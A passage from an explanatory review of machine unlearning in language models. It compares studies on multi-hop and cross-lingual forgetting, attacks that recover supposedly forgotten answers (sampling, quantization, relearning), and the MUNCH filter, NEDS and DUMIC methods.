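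Qian and colleagues' chain results also conflict with those of Choi and colleagues, who found that unlearning suppressed chain questions much less than single-hop ones. In 8 of Qian and colleagues' 18 pairs of model and method, unlearning suppressed chain questions more, including with task vectors on all three models and GA on two. General damage to the models may be one reason. The GA and NPO losses that Qian and colleagues give have no retention term, and a damaged model may fail first on questions that need several steps. Forget quality counts all lost accuracy as forgetting, whatever the cause. Qian and colleagues also graded written answers, whereas the 90% figure in the earlier experiment came from ranking the possible answers.

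Qian and colleagues also don't specify, in the main text or the appendix, whether the forget-quality results cover their dataset based on MQuAKE or the one based on the Harry Potter books. The text reports a forget quality of 93.0% for PALU on MQuAKE with Llama, but PALU's highest score for Llama in those results is 80.6%. If the results come from the Harry Potter dataset, each structure had only 50 or 100 questions (the paper gives both numbers), and some of the eight reversals would reflect a difference of only a few questions. The reversals show that chains don't always survive better, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

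Translation should be a cleaner test than a logic puzzle, because a direct question in Spanish reveals no more about the answer than the same question in English. Choi, Min and Choo made the multilingual model BLOOM unlearn sentences only in English, and found that its scores on the same sentences in other languages barely fell. They concluded that unlearning in one language does not automatically transfer to others.

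The result is weaker evidence of surviving memory than it appears. The score was the share of words, or parts of words, that the model predicted correctly in each sentence. Before any unlearning, the 3-billion-parameter BLOOM scored 35.8% on the English sentences it would be trained to forget and 36.6% on other English sentences. It had no special memory of the target sentences, so the scores that remained in other languages after unlearning may mostly reflect its general ability to predict text.

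Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, avoided this problem by using facts about invented authors, which they translated into five languages. Most methods again failed outside the language used for unlearning. But many also failed to produce statistically significant forgetting in English, so language was not the only obstacle. One method, which identifies and removes the directions in the weights most responsible for the target facts, did work across languages. Forgetting also spread better from English to other languages than the reverse, and better in newer models than in their predecessors. These findings suggest that languages share some of the stored knowledge, and that methods which train on particular wordings leave part of it untouched.

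### Bringing the answer back

Qian and colleagues also tested whether attacks could make the unlearned models recover lost answers. Their recovery rate is the share of successfully unlearned questions that a model answers correctly after the attack. The reported rates are probably for MQuAKE, since PALU's highest rate on Llama, 12.9%, matches the 87.1% robustness given in the text for that dataset.

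The simplest attack changes only how the model selects each word. In the ordinary test, it always chose the most probable next word. Qian and colleagues instead sampled five answers according to the model's probabilities and accepted any correct one. Llama then recovered 49.2% of the single-hop answers and 59.1% of the multi-hop answers it had lost under NPO. Across all methods and models, single-hop recovery ranged from 4.0% to 96.0%. Many of the lost answers were therefore still fairly probable.

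Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits, to make it smaller and cheaper to run. If unlearning has moved the weights only slightly, the rounding can cancel the change. Rounding to four bits restored 82.3% of the single-hop answers that Llama had lost under NPO, and 81.8% of the multi-hop answers. Because rounding gave the model no new information or extra attempts, the high single-hop recovery rates are the study's best evidence that knowledge remained in the weights.

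Multi-hop answers came back more often than single-hop ones in 14 of the 18 method-model pairs under sampling and in 14 under quantization. The exceptions under sampling were GA on Qwen3-14B and attention shifting on all three models, with a tie on the largest. The exceptions under quantization were NPO on the two smaller models, attention shifting on Llama, and task vectors on Qwen3-32B.

Qian and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that unlearning leaves deeper connections between facts intact. Guessing could explain some of it, because five attempts at a question whose answer is a continent will often include the right one by luck. Quantization allows only one attempt, and with it the difference was under 3 points in 6 of the 14 pairs.

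A low recovery rate under one attack does not prove removal either. Quantization restored none of the single-hop answers that Qwen3-32B had lost under attention shifting, but sampling restored 90.8% of them.

Relearning attacks train the model further and check whether the forgotten knowledge returns. If the new training data contains the answers, the model may just be learning them again, so researchers need a control. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses a model retrained without the forget set. When trained on the forget set, models unlearned with GA, NPO or refusal training learned the answers faster than this control, which is evidence that they had kept some trace of the forgotten knowledge.

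Another control is to leave the answers out of the new training data. *BLUR* (2025) describes models that regained forgotten biosecurity knowledge after training on harmless general text. Since the text didn't teach them the answers, the knowledge must have survived in some form. For the same reason, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) measures recovery on questions that the new training data doesn't cover.

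Recovery is common, but some unlearning holds up well by that measure. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), further training on two of five forgotten topics restored 3 of 60 answers on the other three topics after 200 steps, and 9 of 60 after 1,000. A model unlearned with the paper's method, JensUn, also gave no forgotten answers after quantization to eight or four bits.

A model may also resist relearning because unlearning has badly damaged its general behaviour, so low recovery does not by itself show that unlearning worked. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. After further training, the version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little.

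Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for traces of knowledge without attacking the model. They compared its internal activity on a question about a topic such as Harry Potter with its activity on the same question with the names replaced. Across many questions, the differences tend to point in a common direction if the model knows the topic, but they scatter if it doesn't. This measure separated Harry Potter from invented authors in all ten models they tested.

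After GA, Llama-3-8B's answers had no measurable overlap with the correct ones, but two of the main measures of this internal pattern had hardly changed. This supports the suspicion, which Ren and colleagues also discuss, that methods meant to remove knowledge often only suppress it.

However, the pattern is a poor predictor of whether an attack will succeed. More scatter was associated with less recovery when Peleg and colleagues put examples in the prompt, but with more recovery under two other attacks. The pattern also describes a whole topic, so it can't show whether the model has kept a particular fact about that topic.

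## MUNCH and repairs in the model's weights

If a model has unlearned a single fact but still answers chain questions that use it, a developer can block those questions or change the weights further. Choi and colleagues block them with MUNCH (multi-hop unlearning via uncertainty threshold), a filter placed around a model that has already unlearned the single facts. Two methods from 2026, NEDS and DUMIC, change the weights instead.

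### How MUNCH decides when to refuse

OpenAI's GPT-4o first splits the chain question into single-hop subquestions, following three worked examples in its prompt. The subquestions refer to earlier answers with phrases like "that person", so GPT-4o can write them all before any are answered. The original model, a copy from before unlearning, then answers them in order. Its input for each subquestion also includes the earlier subquestions and its answers to them.

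The unlearned model doesn't write any answers. It only scores how improbable it finds each answer $a_i$ to subquestion $q_i$, using the negative log-likelihood:

$$u_i = -\log \pi_{\theta'}(a_i \mid q_i)$$

Here $\theta'$ stands for the unlearned model's parameters. If any score is above a fixed threshold, MUNCH responds with a refusal such as "I don't know". Otherwise, it returns the answer to the last subquestion.

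Suppose a developer has set the threshold at 4 and has made a model unlearn that Elon Musk runs Tesla. Someone then asks where Tesla's CEO was born. The scores in this example are invented.

| Subquestion | Original model's answer | Unlearned model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the CEO of Tesla? | Elon Musk | 9.2 |
| What is the birthplace of that person? | Pretoria | 0.7 |

A score of 9.2 means that the unlearned model gives "Elon Musk" a probability of about 0.0001, while a score of 0.7 means a probability of about 0.5. The first score is above the threshold, so MUNCH returns a refusal, even though the model can still give Musk's birthplace. A learned shortcut from Tesla's CEO to Pretoria would not change this result, because MUNCH checks each link separately.

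The example also shows why MUNCH needs the original model, which supplies the answer that unlearning has made improbable. If the unlearned model answered the first subquestion itself, it would output a name it assigned high probability, and the score would probably be low.

To save computation, Choi and colleagues add a memory, which is a list of the forgotten facts. Contriever, a small retrieval model, compares each subquestion with this list, and MUNCH skips the scoring when there is a close match. Choi and colleagues write that they use the memory "in practice" but publish no results without it, so it is unclear how much of MUNCH's success comes from the model's uncertainty and how much from looking facts up in the list.

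### What the filter blocked and what it cost

Choi and colleagues compared MUNCH with an adapted version of MeLLo, a fact-editing method introduced in the MQuAKE paper. The adapted version also keeps a list of forgotten facts. GPT-4o splits the question and answers each subquestion, and the method refuses if an answer matches the most relevant fact on the list. The table gives probing accuracy on chain questions, in percent, for Llama. The no-filter and MUNCH columns use the model unlearned with NPO and retention training, while the MeLLo column uses the original model.

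| Forget set | Chain questions | No filter | MUNCH | Adapted MeLLo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Forget set | 92.3 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| 1% | Retained | 96.7 | 75.1 | 84.8 |
| 5% | Forget set | 90.0 | 7.4 | 17.5 |
| 5% | Retained | 95.4 | 86.2 | 84.8 |
| 10% | Forget set | 79.6 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| 10% | Retained | 84.1 | 67.3 | 84.8 |

When the model had to forget 5% of the facts, MUNCH removed more than 90% of the correct answers on forget-set chains and just under 10% of those on retained chains. ROUGE-L recall for the written answers fell by similar proportions, from 29.1% to 2.8% on forget-set chains and from 34.5% to 31.6% on retained chains. If refusals count as wrong answers, MUNCH refused about nine in ten of the questions it should have refused and about one in ten of those it should have answered.

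Two thirds of the facts that Llama had been trained to forget still ranked first, but a fact can rank first and still have become much less probable. NPO with retention training raised the language modelling loss from 0.6 to 8.8 on forgotten single-hop facts, but only to 2.9 on retained ones. The threshold uses this difference in loss.

With NPO on Llama and 5% of the facts to forget, MUNCH lost 9.2 percentage points on retained chains. This was also its smallest loss among the 18 combinations of model, unlearning method and forget-set size. With the same model and method, it lost 21.6 points at 1% and 16.8 at 10%. MUNCH kept more of the retained chains than MeLLo in only 2 of the 18 combinations, but the comparison puts MUNCH at a disadvantage because MeLLo avoids the damage that unlearning does. At 10%, unlearning had already lowered Llama's score on retained chains to 84.1% before MUNCH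 refused anything.

MeLLo's results raise another problem for MUNCH. In the 5% test, checking answers against a list lowered the original Llama's score on forget-set chains from 98.1% to 17.5% without any unlearning, so most of the benefit doesn't require an unlearned model.

Choi and colleagues chose the threshold by comparing the scores of the forget set with those of a validation part of the retain set. They measured retention on separate test questions, but they describe no separate test portion for the forget set, so the 7.4% comes from the same forget set they used in choosing the threshold. Fitting one number to hundreds of facts probably doesn't make the result look much better than it is, and a developer would know which facts to forget anyway. But the experiment doesn't test how well an existing threshold would work for facts unlearned later.

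Some MQuAKE questions are faulty because they leave out a link. If a question doesn't mention the forgotten link, its subquestions probably won't either, and MUNCH will have nothing to detect. But MUNCH blocked about nine in ten forget-set chains, so questions that omit the forgotten link were probably much rarer than missing links overall, which affect 31% of MQuAKE-CF cases.

### Refusing or erasing

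If Musk asked a company to remove his personal information and the company used MUNCH, it would keep a complete copy of the model that still contains the information and consult it for every question. It might also keep a list of the facts he wanted removed. Keeping either is at odds with the purpose of a deletion request. Choi and colleagues concede that MUNCH does not erase multi-hop knowledge from the parameters and that advanced attacks could still extract it.

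MUNCH also does not stop anyone from deducing a forgotten fact. In the Camila Flores example, it should let both supporting facts through, because the model retains them.

There is still a good case for a filter. MUNCH needs no further training, and it should work with any unlearning method that makes the stored answer detectably improbable, although Choi and colleagues tested only GA, DPO and NPO. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) accepts that filters don't meet weight-based definitions of unlearning, but argues that changing the output can be enough when users reach a model only through the developer's API. Ren and colleagues also call suppression the more pragmatic choice, because true removal often means modifying all the parameters and is hard to guarantee. Even erasure doesn't guarantee safe outputs, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, because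 a retrained model can still generalise from the remaining data.

A filter is also easier to correct than a change to the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that leaves the weights unchanged and redirects the model's internal activity when a question resembles forgotten content. It keeps the information it needs in a separate store, so a developer can inspect, adjust or undo each unlearning request. But anyone who removes the store gets the original model back, and the store needs protection because it comes from the data to be forgotten. The paper therefore recommends removing the content from the weights when a developer releases them. MUNCH has the same limitation, since a filter on a company's servers can't protect a model that people run on their own computers.

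The French data protection authority, CNIL, names both retraining and filters as practical ways to comply with the right to erasure. Its guidance, *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), applies that right to models that are not anonymous, but lets developers weigh the sensitivity of the data and the risk of disclosure against the cost of complying. It warns that the options so far are either expensive and delicate or imperfect. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, the authority expects robust filters when retraining would be disproportionate. It prefers general rules against generating personal data to blacklists of people who have made requests, and MUNCH's memory of forgotten facts is close to such a blacklist.

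### NEDS: forgetting a fact while anchoring its neighbours

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, try to remove the fact from the weights without damaging related ones. Their method, neighborhood-expanded distribution shaping (NEDS), adds a second term to the NPO loss:

$$L_{NEDS} = L_{NPO} + \lambda \sum_{n \in \mathcal{N}} w_n\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)\right]$$

NEDS reinforces a set $\mathcal{N}$ of ten facts close to the target in a knowledge graph, each written as a question $x_n$ with its answer $y_n$. The weights $w_n$ and the constant $\lambda$ set how strongly training protects each fact. Ordinary retention training works the same way, but Choi and colleagues drew its facts at random.

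Their benchmark, GONE, takes facts from the knowledge graphs Wikidata and ConceptNet. The models unlearn from direct questions only, but the tests also include paraphrases, inverse questions (which give the object and ask for the subject) and questions that follow a chain of two or three links. Efficacy is 1 minus the average ROUGE-L recall on questions about forgotten facts, so a score of 1 means the output has no words in common with the correct answers. Locality is the average ROUGE-L score on facts the model should keep. The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Wikidata questions.

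| Model | Direct | Inverse | Multi-hop | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.112 | 0.728 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.406 | 0.938 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.698 |

On these figures, NEDS suppressed every chain question, and its locality was only slightly lower than before unlearning. NPO forgot much less, but its locality was far higher than NEDS's. It was even higher than the original model's, which suggests that the score depends partly on how a model phrases its answers.

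The perfect multi-hop score is suspicious. The answers to GONE's multi-hop questions are languages or places, mostly countries and capitals, so a model that had lost one link but otherwise worked normally would sometimes guess correctly. A score of 1.000 means that this practically never happened. The model did not refuse to answer either, since its measured refusal rate was zero. Any output that avoids the correct words, including gibberish, gets full marks for efficacy, and Dahal and colleagues publish no fluency score or sample answers for GONE.

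Dahal and colleagues do measure fluency on RWKU, an older benchmark about real people, and there it barely changed, falling from 705.8 to 701.6. But they used a learning rate one tenth as high on RWKU, so this doesn't show how fluency changed on GONE. Accuracy on neighbouring facts in RWKU fell from 90.7% to 57.7% under NEDS, even though NEDS was designed to protect them, while NPO kept it at 86.7%. They attribute the drop under NEDS to RWKU's neighbours being too entangled with the targets.

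Other measurements in the same paper conflict with the perfect scores. After NEDS, Llama still gave the words of the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.786, down from 0.943. In a test of how badly chosen neighbours affect NEDS, the ordinary version scored only 0.062 on direct forgetting and 0.223 on multi-hop forgetting, with the same model and benchmark. Dahal and colleagues don't explain the difference, and until someone does, the scores of 1.000 are weak evidence that NEDS removes chained knowledge.

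The multi-hop advantage looks even smaller on a second model, Mistral-7B, where NPO alone scored 0.998 on multi-hop forgetting and NEDS scored 0.999. NEDS did improve locality on that model, from 0.717 with NPO to 0.839. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* notes that GONE also includes no recovery attacks. Sampling several answers would be an obvious attack to try on a model that still assigns such high probability to the forgotten words.

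Anchoring has a further drawback when the target can be deduced, because the facts closest to a target in a knowledge graph are often the ones that imply it. In the Camila Flores example, NEDS might reinforce the facts about her husband and Wyatt's father, which would help the model deduce the target.

### DUMIC: cutting the supporting paths

Deep unlearning via minimum inferential cuts (DUMIC), the method proposed in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, deliberately deletes some of those supporting facts. It starts from the target's subject and asks the model for related people, places and things. It also adds candidates decoded from the model's internal activity, because the model's written answers omit some of what it associates with the subject. The search continues until it reaches the target's object or the maximum path length. A judge model then discards any path whose facts don't jointly support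 the target.

Suppose the target fact is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. The search might find three paths, with invented values in brackets for the model's confidence in each fact.

| Path | First fact | Second fact | Third fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Arthur is Ron's father (0.9) | Arthur is Ginny's father (0.6) | |
| B | Molly is Ron's mother (0.8) | Molly is Ginny's mother (0.7) | |
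| C | Fred is Ron's brother (0.9) | Arthur is Fred's father (0.8) | Arthur is Ginny's father (0.6) |

Unlearning all six supporting facts would certainly break the paths, but one fact from each path is enough. DUMIC chooses the set of facts with the lowest total confidence that breaks every path:

$$C^* = \arg\min_{C} \sum_{t \in C} c(t)$$

Here $c(t)$ is the model's confidence in fact $t$, and $C$ ranges over all sets of facts whose removal breaks every path. In the example, the minimum cut contains the two facts about Ginny's parents, whose confidences total 1.3. Removing the fact that Arthur is Ginny's father breaks both path A and path C. The model then unlearns these two facts along with the target, but keeps the facts about Ron and Fred. Minimising total confidence favours deleting facts that the model is less confident in, although these are not necessarily the ones people would miss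 least.

The experiments used facts from the Harry Potter books, and the targets were the 100 with the most supporting paths. Effectiveness is the average score over these paths. A path scores 1 if the unlearned model gets any of its facts wrong. Otherwise, its score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 scores 0.25. Local retention is the share of questions about nearby facts, outside the supporting paths, on which the model gives the same answer as before. The table shows the results for Gemma4-31B, unlearned using NPO with retention training.

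| Facts unlearned | Number of facts | Effectiveness | Local retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 |

Removing every supporting fact broke almost all the paths, but it also changed about 80% of the answers to nearby questions. The minimum cut avoided most of that damage but was much less effective.

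Some of DUMIC's advantage comes from training on more examples. A control on another model, Qwen3.5-27B, again used NPO with retention training. Unlearning the targets alone with 236 training examples, as many as DUMIC used, raised effectiveness from 0.555 to 0.716. DUMIC reached 0.883, so choosing the supporting facts accounts for about half of the total gain. With the other four methods, DUMIC's advantage over the matched control was between 0.033 and 0.065.

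DUMIC can only cut the paths it finds. On Gemma, the search found at least one valid path for 93% of the targets, but only 1,376 paths in all, compared with 2,794 in the reference graph built from the books. Missed paths may also explain why effectiveness fell as the number of targets grew. On Qwen3.5-27B, average effectiveness over five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. The added targets had fewer known supporting paths, and the search may have missed more of them.

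Effectiveness measures only whether supporting paths are broken, so a model that gets everything wrong would score 1. After GA removed all the supporting facts from Gemma, effectiveness was 1.000, but local retention and the score on a general reasoning test were zero. The measure also leaves out the target fact. The experiments include no recovery attacks or chain questions in which the target is one of the links, so they don't show whether DUMIC would stop a model from answering the question about Tesla's CEO.
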